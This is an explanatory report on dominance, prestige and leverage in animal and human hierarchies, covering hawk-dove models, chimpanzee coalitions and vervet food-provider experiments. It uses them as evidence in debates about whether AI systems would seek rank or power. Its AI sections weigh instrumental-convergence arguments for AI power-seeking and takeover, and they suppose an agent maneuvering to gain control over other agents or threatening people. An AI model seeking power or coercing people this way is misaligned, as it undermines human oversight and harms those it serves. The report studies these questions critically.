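# Dominance and prestige hierarchies as evidence about status-seeking in AI

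## The question and its terms

In most animal societies, some members regularly give way to others over food, space or mates. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described this pattern in 1922, drawing on notes he had made at the age of ten about which hens in a chicken yard pecked which. Some hens could peck all the others, and some were pecked by everybody. Biologists now call his "pecking order" a dominance hierarchy. In *The centennial of the pecking order*, Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022) conclude that nearly all animal societies, including human ones, have some kind of dominance hierarchy.

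Humans can also rise in a group because others admire them. So a member who is much more capable than the rest might rule them by force, win their willing deference, or gain no rank at all.

The same puzzle has come up about AI as large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have grown more capable. People who fear an AI takeover point out that intelligence helped individual primates rise in rank, and they expect machines smarter than humans to rise to the top in the same way. Sceptics interpret the evidence differently. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which no machine has gone through.

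### Dominance, prestige and leverage

Rank is an individual's place in a group's order of influence or access to resources, however they gained it. Deference is yielding to someone else's wishes, judgement or claim to a resource. The main routes to rank differ in why others defer.

Dominance is rank that an individual gains and keeps by force, threat or control over what others need. The others yield to avoid harm or loss. Primatologists usually measure it by counting wins in contests. In *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) compared 121 species, counting an encounter as a win when one animal behaved aggressively or neutrally throughout while its opponent only submitted. Under the definition that most biologists now accept, which Strauss and colleagues take from a review by Drews, one animal is dominant over another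 when it wins consistently and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Dominance is therefore a relationship between two individuals, and an animal's dominance rank summarizes its position in the whole network of these relationships.

Prestige is rank that others grant freely, usually because they value a person's skill or knowledge. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) distinguished force from freely given deference, and explained freely given deference as a way for learners to get close to the people worth copying. Competence is the ability to do something well, whether or not anybody values it.

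Dominance, prestige and competence without rank can all exist in the same hospital. A department head who gives the worst shifts to anyone who argues has dominance, even if nobody ever raises a voice. The staff do as the head wants and complain in private. A surgeon has prestige if colleagues bring the surgeon their hardest cases and follow the advice they get, even though the surgeon has no say over shifts. A technician who keeps the scanner running better than anyone else in the city could, but whose opinion nobody asks for, has competence without rank.

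The technician does have leverage, though, which becomes clear when the scanner breaks. Leverage is power that comes from having something others want and cannot take by force. Huchard and colleagues give skills and information as examples and, less obviously, fertilisable eggs. Where males cannot force a mating, they have to negotiate for it, so females gain power over them without winning a fight. Their glossary defines power, the broadest of these terms, as the ability to elicit particular behaviours in others. Coercion and leverage are both ways of getting it.

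The line between leverage and coercion is blurry. If the technician asks for a raise before fixing the scanner, that looks like bargaining, but letting it be known that departments which cause trouble will wait longest for repairs looks much more like what the department head does with the shifts. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019) counts the threat of withholding resources as dominance, while Huchard and colleagues reserve that word for rank based on coercion and treat leverage as non-coercive. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake* (2020), a comparison of children with other primates, notes that there is no commonly accepted classification of such asymmetries. One sensible test is whether the other party yields to gain something or to escape a punishment, though in many real cases it will be both.

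### Motive, strategy and outcome

A larger source of confusion is that writers use "dominance" for a motive, a strategy, an outcome and a trait. *Social power motives, gendered traits, and aggression in eSports* (2026) treats it as a motive, one of three separate reasons for wanting influence, alongside prestige and leadership. *Rebels with a cause?* (2023) treats it as a strategy, the use of force or threats to strengthen one's position. Strauss and colleagues use it for an outcome, a settled pattern of who yields to whom. Personality psychologists also use it for a stable trait. *Whither dominance?* (2024) lists both adjectives such as "assertive" and "forceful" and questionnaire items about wanting control over other people, so a single trait score can mix how people act with what they want.

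Primatologists had this kind of problem in the mid-twentieth century. They often used access to food or mating success to measure dominance. Then, as Strauss and colleagues recount, studies began to show that aggression, mating and access to food were often not correlated, and some researchers doubted that the concept of dominance was useful.

This report distinguishes between motives, strategies and outcomes because any of them can occur without the others. A motive is wanting rank. A strategy is something an individual does that could bring rank, such as threatening or impressing people. An outcome is holding rank.

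Wanting status does not guarantee it, and may even make it harder to get. In *Be careful what you wish for*, Choi and Anderson (2024) report five preregistered studies with 1,811 participants. In the first, 164 working people each rated three coworkers. The third of coworkers who seemed to want status most averaged 4.46 on a seven-point scale of respect and admiration, compared with 4.93 for the third who seemed to want it least. The gap is modest, and a survey cannot show which way the causation runs. A later experiment tested this by having participants read about a hard-working, pleasant colleague called Kevin or Katherine. Some learned that a desire for status drove the colleague's behaviour, others that a desire for achievement did, and a third group learned nothing about motives. Although the behaviour was identical, participants granted less status to the colleague who wanted it. Statistical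 analysis suggested that this was mainly because people who seemed to want status also seemed more selfish, in that they were less willing to use their abilities for the group. These studies measure the desire that other people perceive, so somebody who hides it well may not lose status for it.

Someone can also use a strategy without having the motive usually associated with it. A nightclub bouncer uses the threat of force all evening but may care only about wages. Strategies can fail, too, as shouting at a customs officer usually does.

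In some species, animals commonly gain rank without any strategy for winning it. Among spotted hyenas and many Old World monkeys, offspring inherit their rank from their mother. *Demographic turnover can be a leading driver of hierarchy dynamics* (2023), which draws on thirty years of observation in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve, describes two rules that hyenas predictably follow. Descendants of the same female hold adjacent ranks, and younger offspring rank above their older siblings. A young hyena can therefore outrank others without being better at anything. Competence also does not reliably lead to high rank. The 2019 research on naturally occurring human groups found hierarchies based on both prestige and dominance, and neither kind of rank corresponded to how much members knew about the task.

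Arguments about AI often confuse these levels. LeCun said at a conference in India in February 2026 that the human desire for domination comes from "us being social animals who crave prestige" (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). But somebody who craves prestige wants others to defer freely, and threats are a poor way to get that. A craving for prestige and a drive to dominate are different motives, and a machine could possibly end up with only one of them. The confusion also happens in the opposite direction. If an AI system threatens somebody, that is evidence about its strategy, but it doesn't settle whether the system has anything like a wish for rank.

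### Status-seeking and power-seeking

Status-seeking is acting to raise one's rank, by whatever route. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep the means to bring about outcomes, and it requires no interest in rank. A lone castaway who stores water and sharpens tools is seeking power in this sense. The AI literature uses "power" in this broad sense, whereas primatologists always use it to mean power over another individual.

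People seem to want status partly for its own sake. In *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which makes it close to prestige. They argue that the desire for status is fundamental because people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much status others give them.

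People can also want rank as a means to something else. In a reply to the LessWrong post *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a commenter who had been chief executive of several companies reported never wanting to dominate anyone, only to meet the goals promised to shareholders. Such testimony calls for a little caution because, given Choi and Anderson's results, people have a good reason to deny wanting status. Some experimental evidence does support the general idea. *Cheating at the Top* (2021) links dominance as a personality trait to dishonesty, and reports that dominant people pursue personal advantages even when no competitor is around. It suggests that they may seek power mainly for the resources and freedom from constraint it brings, rather than for its own sake. The findings allow for this possibility but do not prove it.

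A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with another goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the claim that power is a "convergent" instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for a very wide range of final goals. Staying in existence is the clearest example, since an agent that no longer exists cannot do what it was meant to do. Resources and information are also useful for many goals. None of this assumes that the agent evolved in a social group or cares what others think of it, so an argument for power-seeking in AI does not need evidence from primates.

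Even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with money, which serves nearly everybody's goals. Most people would not rob a bank, even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. The pursuit of money and power also varies in degree. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, but few would rob a bank for more, and almost nobody sets out to rule the world. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from power-seeking has to show that AI agents would be at the far end of that range, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show this.

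Status-seeking and power-seeking can look alike when rank helps an agent reach other goals. An AI agent with no interest in its standing might still try to be put in charge of a team of other agents if that would help it finish its task. An observer who saw only this attempt could not tell the agent from one that wanted the position for its own sake. The difference would appear once the position stopped being useful, because the first agent would then have no reason to keep it.

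### How developers make an AI agent

Animals get their dispositions from evolution and experience, while an AI agent gets them from training. Developers do not write most of the agent's behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages.

In pre-training, developers train a neural network to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of data, much of it text that people wrote. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections when it predicts wrongly, and the result is called a "base model". Predicting human writing well requires some grasp of what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story that a base model completed. Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a senior job, but David secretly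 wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. The model had nothing to gain from the job, but it could write the scene because human text is full of people who compete for position.

Post-training then turns the base model into something useful. Developers may train it further on examples of good work in some field. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn higher scores more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from tasks with checkable results, such as solving a maths problem or writing code. In both cases the score depends on what the system did, so two systems could earn the same score for different reasons, much as Kevin could work hard out of a love of status or achievement.

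Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, think that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, human and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant" that users talk to. If they are right, AI systems could acquire human attitudes to rank through training, without evolving them. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether anything besides the Assistant character steers what a model does.

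A trained agent is an AI system whose behaviour was shaped by training and which takes actions over several steps. Developers build one by taking a model that would otherwise only answer questions and adding "scaffolding", software that lets it plan ahead and act on the world. Tarsney describes the basic arrangement, in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the scaffolding carries out the plan and updates it as results come back.

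## How coercive rank is won and kept in primate groups

Primates that live in groups compete for food and mates with the same companions for years. Fighting over every fig would be very harmful, so most of them work out who yields to whom and keep to that order. Biologists have learned a lot about this process from fish, birds and deer.

### From a contest to a settled order

Coercive rank starts with a contest over something that two animals both want. Each has a reason to find out beforehand who would win, because a fight takes time and energy and can end in injury or death. Tibbetts, Pardo-Sanchez and Weise (2022), in *The establishment and maintenance of dominance hierarchies*, review how animals assess this. An animal's fighting ability, or "resource holding potential", depends on traits such as size, weapons, skill and physical condition. Some animals carry on until they reach their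 own limit, so the weaker one gives up first. Others compare themselves with the rival, which is more accurate but more demanding. Motivation matters too, since a hungry animal fights harder for food than one that has just eaten.

Much of this assessment happens before any animal is hurt. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and then lock antlers. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) explains why a contest might escalate in this order. The first displays take little effort and carry little risk, but they reveal little. More demanding and dangerous displays reveal more and come later, mainly when the rivals are closely matched. Roaring is fairly reliable evidence of size or strength because a weak stag would find it too exhausting, or impossible, to sound like a strong one.

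The likely loser of a contest usually submits. It is then more likely to lose again, and the winner is more likely to win again. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* describes two possible reasons for this "winner-loser effect": the contest may change an animal's hormones, and so its fighting ability, or it may change how the animal perceives that ability. In some models the paper reviews, a hierarchy emerges even among animals that began as equals. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* suggests this could happen quickly. In its model, simulated pairs typically settled their relationship in their first contest, and most of the fighting and damage came early.

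Animals also learn from fights they only watch. If A beats B and B beats C, an onlooker can guess that A would beat C. This avoids many fights, since a group of 20 contains 190 pairs. In *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy in a Large Group*, Doi and Nakamaru (2023) simulated animals that made such guesses and others that relied only on their own contests. The guessers did better because they established a hierarchy sooner. Something similar may happen in real fish. Tibbetts and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly all groups of cichlids formed a linear hierarchy when the fish lived together, but only half did when the fish met only in pairs.

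Once ranks are established, threats and occasional punishment are often enough to maintain them. Dominant meerkats, for instance, drive out subordinates that try to breed. A group with few fights can therefore still be very coercive, and an observer who counted only bites would miss that coercion.

### When fighting pays

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that animals limited their aggression for the good of the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price offered an explanation based on individual advantage. Biologists often credit their paper with the hawk-dove game, but Leimar and McNamara point out that it used a computer simulation of several more complicated strategies. The simpler game shows the logic more clearly.

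Two animals of the same species meet over a resource of value V. A "hawk" escalates until it wins or gets injured, while a "dove" retreats if the other escalates. Losing a fight costs C. If the two are equally strong, these are the average payoffs to the first animal, as *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* sets them out:

| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
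| **Animal plays hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Animal plays dove** | 0 | V/2 |

A hawk facing another hawk has an even chance of gaining the prize, worth V, or losing C. A hawk facing a dove gets the whole prize, and two doves get half of it each on average.

Let p be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2. If C is greater than V, these are equal when p = V/C. Carr (2025), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, uses V = 2 and C = 10, which gives 20% hawks, with both types earning 0.8 per encounter. This share is stable. If only 10% were hawks, a hawk would earn 1.4 and a dove 0.9, so hawks would become more common. If half were hawks, a hawk would lose 1 per encounter on average while a dove gained 0.5, so hawks would become rarer.

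The 20% could mean that a fifth of the animals always play hawk or that every animal plays hawk a fifth of the time. Either way, only one encounter in 25 becomes a fight. A population of only doves would do better, earning 1 per encounter, so this restraint isn't for the good of the species. But such a population would not last, because the first hawk in it would earn 2.

Real rivals are seldom equal. Suppose an animal would win with probability q against a rival that is certain to fight back. If V is the value of winning and C is the harm from losing, fighting earns the animal qV − (1 − q)C on average and yielding earns it nothing, so fighting is better only if q is greater than C/(V + C). With V = 2 and C = 10, the threshold is about 0.83. Even an animal with an 80% chance of winning should back down, since fighting would earn it 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 on average.

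In their version of the game, Doi and Nakamaru set q = 1/(1 + e^(−d/a)), where d is the animal's advantage in fighting ability and a is larger when luck plays a bigger part in fights. The threshold then becomes d > a × ln(C/V), or about 1.6a in the example. The more fights depend on luck, the larger the advantage an animal needs before it should risk one.

The threshold also helps explain why fights are sometimes deadly. If the prize were worth 8 instead of 2, an animal would need only a 56% chance of winning, and once V is at least as large as C, every animal in the basic game should play hawk. Leimar and McNamara give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death even though they are probably related. At most one of them can inherit the colony, so a queen gains little by withdrawing.

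When the risk of injury is serious, beliefs about the rival matter a great deal. In the example with a prize of 2, if one animal's chance of winning is anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.83, neither animal would gain by fighting an opponent that was sure to fight back. Whichever animal convinces the other that it will fight can take the prize without fighting. An ambitious animal could therefore succeed without becoming stronger, either by finding allies, who raise its real chance of winning, or by making its rivals overestimate that chance.

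### Allies and mothers

The primatologist Frans de Waal described how allies affect rank in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), his account of a colony at the zoo in Arnhem. In 1976 a male called Luit began to challenge Yeroen, the established alpha male. Luit attacked females who sat with Yeroen, and a younger male, Nikkie, helped keep them away from Yeroen. Yeroen lost the females' support and then his position. But he soon formed a coalition with Nikkie, and by the end of 1977 Nikkie was alpha, with Luit below him. Yeroen, who was past his prime, got more chances to mate than he had under Luit.

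Nikkie's rank depended on his partnership with Yeroen. When it broke down in 1980, Luit returned to the top almost at once. About ten weeks later, Nikkie and Yeroen attacked Luit in the night quarters, and he died of his injuries.

Yeroen could not have regained his influence by strength alone. Nikkie relied on his support, which gave Yeroen leverage over him, and together they coerced Luit. The colony was small and captive, so a losing male could not leave for a few weeks as he might in a forest. Luit's killing in particular may have been due as much to confinement in the night quarters as to the way chimpanzees normally compete.

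Inherited rank among macaques also depends on allies. A young macaque can displace a much larger monkey because its mother and other relatives will help it if the larger monkey resists. Tibbetts and colleagues describe such inheritance as a convention, since a mother's rank doesn't indicate how well her offspring fights. The convention still needs enforcement, and a spotted hyena without enough support can lose its inherited rank to an animal below it.

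One possible reason strong animals put up with such a system, which Tibbetts and colleagues discuss, is that animals follow conventions when fighting over rank would harm them more than high rank would benefit them. Savannah baboons of all ranks reproduce, and they rely on conventions. Meerkats fight for high rank, which is much more valuable to them because dominant meerkats kill the offspring of subordinates.

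Male chimpanzees compete aggressively for rank, while females largely wait their turn, with older females ranking higher. In *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, a review of the long-running field study at Gombe in Tanzania, Wilson (2021) reports that high-ranking females reproduce faster and keep a steadier weight, probably because they feed in areas with more food. But a female's reproductive success seems to depend more on how long she lives than on her rank, so there may be little point in risking injury to rise sooner.

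### Mike and the paraffin cans

The best-known case of a clever animal gaining rank also comes from Gombe. Jane Goodall, who began the study there in 1960, described it in *In the Shadow of Man* (1971). A chimpanzee called Mike ranked near the bottom of the adult males, and most of the others threatened him. He then started taking empty paraffin cans from Goodall's camp and knocking them along in front of him as he charged at groups of males. With practice he could keep three cans going at once. The loud noise scattered the other males, who afterwards came back to him with submissive grunts and began to groom him. Within about four months Mike had replaced Goliath as alpha male, apparently without winning a serious fight. He remained alpha for several years, long after Goodall had hidden the cans.

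In terms of the hawk-dove model, the cans raised the other males' estimate of Mike's chances in a fight without making him a better fighter. Once they had formed the habit of yielding, he no longer needed the cans. This was still dominance, because the others gave way to a large animal charging at them and making a loud noise, and nothing in Goodall's account suggests that they valued his skill with cans or wanted to learn it. Mike's case shows that ingenuity can make up for a lack of strength or allies, and that a clever individual may use its cleverness to coerce others instead of earning their goodwill.

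Mike's case alone cannot show how often cleverness wins rank, or that the cleverest chimpanzee usually ends up in charge. A male who tried something equally clever and failed would probably not have become famous. Nobody tested whether Mike was more intelligent than the males he frightened. He may have been unusually determined, or Goliath may have been losing his nerve anyway. Humans also supplied the cans, and the bananas that drew the chimpanzees to camp and gave them more to compete over.

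### How much species differ

Even closely related species differ in how much rank matters. Primatologists describe macaque species as more "despotic" or "tolerant". In tolerant species, fights are milder, subordinates fight back more often, and opponents make up more often. Gomez-Melara, Acosta-Naranjo and colleagues (2021), in *Dominance style predicts differences in food retrieval strategies*, put out food for groups of 53 despotic Japanese macaques, 19 moderately tolerant Barbary macaques and 33 tolerant moor macaques.

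The moor macaques took food with others present in 78% of trials, compared with about half for the other two groups. Low-ranking Japanese macaques were more likely than moor macaques to take food when a dominant animal was facing away or attacking another monkey. They were also more likely to pick it up while walking past without slowing down, which made the theft hard to see. The researchers note that monkeys could learn these tricks by trial and error, without understanding what others see or think. They studied only one group of each species, so some of the differences may be between the groups rather than the species. Still, the results suggest that cleverness can help low-ranking animals in a strict hierarchy get food despite their rank.

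Before they are fully grown, male chimpanzees dominate all the females. Among bonobos, their closest relatives, males are also larger than females but often yield to them. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined records from six wild communities, covering 30 community-years between 1993 and 2021. Females won 61% of 1,786 conflicts with males, and an average female outranked about 70% of the males in her community.

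The researchers tested three explanations, and the data did not support the first two. The first was that where there are many males, some lose to other males so often that they start losing to females too, through the winner-loser effect. But females had no more power in communities with a higher proportion of males. The second was that females gain leverage when several show signs of fertility at once, because no male can then monopolize them all.

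Females won more conflicts and held higher ranks in communities and years with more female coalitions, 85% of which targeted males. The females in a community are usually unrelated, having moved there from elsewhere, so they don't need family ties to act together. They also don't often need to do much damage. In two of the communities, the researchers suspected injuries to males after only two of 57 such attacks. Human groups sometimes act together against bullies too.

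This is fairly good evidence that coalitions can outweigh strength, but it is only a correlation, and females who already dominate males may find it safer to attack them. In some versions of the analysis, the link also fell just short of statistical significance. Female dominance among bonobos varies more than their reputation suggests. Females won all the recorded conflicts with males in one community in 1998, but only 18% in another in 2016. In every community, a male held the top rank in at least some years, and in several, the top male's mother lived there too.

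### Solitary and clever species

Orangutans are intelligent and spend much of their time alone, but they still have dominance relationships. They are therefore a poor example for people who doubt that AI will seek to dominate, who sometimes cite them to suggest that dominance belongs to social animals and has little to do with intelligence. Cheryl Knott and colleagues reported in 2008 that when two wild female orangutans have a relationship, one tends to yield to the other. Fully developed males, which have large cheek pads, rarely tolerate each other. Their long calls carry far through the forest, and rivals often move away when they hear a male they want to avoid. Personality ratings also show a dominance trait in orangutans, although it accounts for less of the difference between individuals than extraversion does, whereas in the other great apes dominance accounts for the most.

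Elephants are intelligent and highly social, and they also form dominance hierarchies, though some species have stronger ones than others. Elizabeth Archie and colleagues found in 2006 that older and larger females in Kenya's Amboseli park consistently dominated younger and smaller ones in their families. Unlike macaques, these females did not inherit rank from their mothers. Shermin de Silva and colleagues reported in 2017 that female Asian elephants in Sri Lanka had a much weaker and less orderly hierarchy than African savannah elephants. Among males, motivation can outweigh size. A male in musth, a periodic state of high testosterone and aggression, can dominate a larger male that is not.

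Hierarchies are plausibly weaker among animals that seldom meet, because they have fewer chances to form a settled order, and among those that can easily feed elsewhere, because they have less reason to fight for rank. Intelligence does not seem to prevent dominance, but it does not by itself determine how strong a hierarchy is. Dominance among orangutans does not show that they want rank for its own sake, since a male that drives off a rival may only want to mate with a nearby female.

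### Do cleverer animals rank higher?

If intelligence regularly led to dominance, high-ranking animals should do better on cognitive tests. *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities through an operant conditioning task*, a study of wild baboons, gives reasons to expect this and reasons to expect the opposite. Dominant animals may have had better food when young, and they can work on a puzzle without others pushing them aside. Subordinates may have had to become clever to get anything at all, and some low-ranking baboons run ahead to reach food before a dominant one arrives.

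In primates, most of the results show no relationship between rank and performance on cognitive tasks. Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, tested 119 adult Japanese macaques of low, middle and high rank from a very large free-ranging group, although not every monkey did all eight tasks. Rank did not predict success at the physical tasks, such as remembering where food was, or at the social ones, such as judging what a person could see. For the self-control tasks, the researchers highlight grooming ties instead of rank. Monkeys with strong grooming ties to well-connected partners were better at reaching around a transparent tube for food instead of grabbing straight at it. Being well connected may depend more on self-control than being dominant does.

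The review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* also reports that rank did not affect performance on any of a broad set of tasks in olive baboons, long-tailed macaques, ring-tailed lemurs or ruffed lemurs.

In other animals, the link between rank and cognitive performance is less consistent. Dominant starlings, mice, voles and chickadees have typically learned or remembered better than subordinates, according to the background to *Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task*. But much of that research used pairs or small groups, and in a group of long-tailed macaques the subordinates made fewer errors. Even in mice, five of the eight cognitive comparisons listed in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Social Dominance Status and Common Behavioral Phenotypes in Male Laboratory Mice* found no difference between dominants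 and subordinates, and the other three did not all favor the same rank.

When rank and performance are correlated, rank may be affecting performance instead of the other way round. Langley, van Horik and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants*, investigated this by testing birds before they had any adult rank. They taught 149 chicks that the upper of two covered wells held a mealworm, released them into the wild and caught 22 adult males the next spring, 11 of which they had reared. How well a male had learned as a chick did not predict his adult rank, but his most recent rank did predict how well he learned as an adult, even though he was living with females and no rival males when he took the test. With so few birds, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of early learning on rank, but it shows why a correlation among adults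 is weak evidence that intelligence leads to dominance.

Rank can also distort test results. Langley and colleagues mention an earlier study in which long-tailed macaques made fewer errors after falling in rank, possibly because maintaining a high rank had been stressful. They also describe subordinate rhesus macaques that had already learned to solve a food-choice task but did not use what they knew when dominant monkeys were present, so an observer who saw them only in those conditions would have underestimated them.

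## What other primates do when one animal has a useful skill

To see how a useful skill affects an animal's standing, researchers have given one member of a group an ability that the others lack and could benefit from, then watched how they treat it. They have done this with macaques, vervet monkeys and baboons, usually by teaching one animal to operate a machine that releases food for the whole group. This is a more direct test than comparing animals that already differ in rank, because those animals may differ in many other ways too.

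### Low-ranking specialists

In *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, Stammbach (1988) first made sure that every monkey in a colony of long-tailed macaques could get food by pulling a lever. He then trained a lower-ranking member of a subgroup to work a harder machine, which released food only when a monkey pulled three levers in the right order. The others could not work it, so they depended on the specialist. Stammbach repeated the procedure with other monkeys, for a total of eight specialists.

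Mainly high-ranking monkeys tried to share the food. At first they chased the specialist away from the machine, which left them without food because no other monkey could work it. Over the trials they began to hold back, and the specialist soon let them sit nearby. Some monkeys followed the specialist to the machine or overtook it on the way, so they evidently expected food. Stammbach also watched the monkeys while the machine was switched off and the specialist could not provide food. They still groomed the specialist more and stayed close to it.

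Stammbach had predicted several of these changes, but they all appeared together in only seven of the 55 relationships between a specialist and another monkey. Where friendliness increased, the increase mostly corresponded to how much food the other monkey had gained. He mentions no rise in rank in his summary of the findings, and he still calls the specialist a subordinate when he describes high-ranking monkeys sitting beside it.

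Blersch, Vandeleest and colleagues (2024), in *What you have, not who you know*, measured rank directly. They trained a mid-ranking female in a captive group of 169 rhesus macaques. Once a day for four weeks, staff signaled her to pull a dummy lever and then opened a box of food by remote control. Staff filled the box the night before so that the other monkeys would connect the food with her instead of with people.

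She ranked 43rd among the 83 adults both before and during the experiment. The others treated her differently, though not always to her advantage. Observers recorded 36 acts of aggression against her, up from 10 in the four weeks before, and the number of monkeys responsible rose from 10 to 26. She also received seven silent bared-teeth displays, up from none. Rhesus macaques use this signal sparingly, to accept a lower position. Blersch and colleagues found that she received four more grooming bouts than she gave before the experiment and 18 more during it.

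The grooming result is less certain than the rise in aggression. Its reported p-value of 0.048 is consistent with a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. The two-sided test that the researchers used for their other comparisons would give about 0.10.

Higher-ranking monkeys may have attacked her to reassert their rank over her, or they may have been fighting over the food she stood beside. The researchers lean towards the first explanation because the bared-teeth displays suggest that some monkeys had begun to see her as more powerful. But they studied only one provider, so something unrelated to the box could have caused any of these changes.

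### Grooming as payment

Monkeys enjoy being groomed, but a monkey that spends an hour grooming a companion cannot use that hour to feed or watch for predators. Primates often seem to give grooming in return for something else. In 1994 Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed that such exchanges work like markets, an idea called biological market theory. Animals choose whom to trade with, and the "exchange rate" depends on supply and demand. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2013) add in *Supply and Demand Determine the Market Value of Access to Infants* that the rate also depends on a trader's ability to outbid its competitors.

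*Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers* (Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues, 2009) gives several examples of animals trading grooming for something they want. Female monkeys groom a mother for longer before she lets them handle her infant when the group has few newborns. Subordinates groom dominants for longer before feeding beside them when food is short, so high-ranking animals also have something to trade. The animals don't need to understand supply and demand, because a mother only has to move away if the groomer stops too soon.

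The researchers then created their own market in two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa by training one low-ranking female in each group to open a container. The container held five pieces of apple, which the monkeys could see through a plastic mesh but could not reach (Yong, 2009, *Monkeynomics*). When the trained female touched the lid, a researcher opened it by remote control. Before the training, each female had groomed the others much more than they groomed her, because a low-ranking monkey has little else to offer. Once she could provide food, the others groomed her more than she groomed them.

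Next, the researchers added a second container and trained another low-ranking female to open it. She also began to receive more grooming. Noë, one of the researchers, writes on his project page, *Vervet monkeys*, that the first provider's grooming ratio fell about halfway back to where it had started. The first provider was as skilled as before and had lost only her monopoly, so the vervets cannot have been rewarding skill alone.

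This does not quite prove there was a market, because the researchers also divided the apple between the two containers. The first provider now delivered less food, so monkeys that groomed her in proportion to what she brought them would also have groomed her less. If the researchers had kept the first container full after adding the second, that would have helped to separate the two explanations.

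Food that a monkey keeps for itself does not seem to attract grooming. In *Wild female vervet monkeys change grooming patterns and partners*, researchers fed two adult females in each of four wild groups, one at a time, for two weeks. These females spent less time feeding and had more time to socialise, and their ratio of grooming given to grooming received rose. The providers' ratio fell, which suggests that other monkeys were responding to what they could get from them.

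### Leverage over stronger animals

In *Beyond dominance* (2002), the primatologist Rebecca Lewis argued that dominance is only one kind of power and that leverage is another. A stronger animal can take a piece of apple from a weaker one by force, but it can't take the weaker animal's knowledge of how to open a box.

A later vervet experiment shows how much a weak animal can achieve this way. Fruteau, van Damme and Noe (2013), in *Vervet monkey solve a multi-player 'forbidden-circle' game by queuing to learn restraint*, trained a low-ranking female in each of three groups to open a container holding a large amount of food. The higher-ranking monkeys could have eaten most of the food as soon as the container was open, but she opened it only when all of them (three, five or eight, depending on the group) stayed outside an imaginary circle around it. The circle's radius was about ten metres,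 according to *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a parrot study that the vervet experiment inspired.

The dominant monkeys learned to stay back by trial and error, without being taught, one at a time and in order of rank from the top down. Those who had already learned had to wait while others kept getting too close, but high-ranking monkeys did not appear to police the slow learners. Once every dominant monkey stayed back from the start, the provider opened the container almost at once.

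A low-ranking female thus controlled where up to eight stronger monkeys could stand, apparently without threatening any of them. She may not have intended this. A monkey that was just afraid to approach food near dominants would have behaved the same way, and the dominants would have learned the same lesson. Her leverage required only that the others could not get the food without her and that she sometimes did not open the container.

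The rhesus provider had less opportunity to refuse, because staff decided when she should pull the lever. Monkeys that attacked her may therefore have had little to lose. This could partly explain why aggression against her rose, while Stammbach's high-ranking macaques learned to leave their specialist alone. The species and the experiments also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Rank can determine whom a monkey works with even when others need its help. In *Induced Cooperation to Access a Shareable Reward Increases the Hierarchical Segregation* (2011), Pansini gave three groups of wild vervets pairs of joined feeders, one black and one white. Two monkeys in each group, one chosen for its fairly high rank and one for its low rank, could operate only the black feeders. All the others could operate only the white ones, so no monkey could eat without a partner from the other set.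 Although black-feeder partners were scarce, high-ranking monkeys still shared mostly with other high-ranking monkeys, and low-ranking monkeys with each other. Kinship, sex and age did not explain the pairings.

Researchers also protected the monopolies in most of these experiments by controlling which animals could open the machines. In the wild, other monkeys might learn a skill by watching the first animal that had it. That animal would then lose leverage, as the first vervet provider did when a second one appeared.

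### Valuing the food or the skill

If primates groom a skilled animal more while food is available, they may value only the outcome, which is getting food, or they may also credit the animal with competence. Only the second attitude is much like prestige. Similarly, a family may be friendly to a neighbour with a swimming pool in July and forget about him by October because they only want somewhere to swim. If they still ask his advice in winter when they want to build their own pool, they are crediting him with competence.

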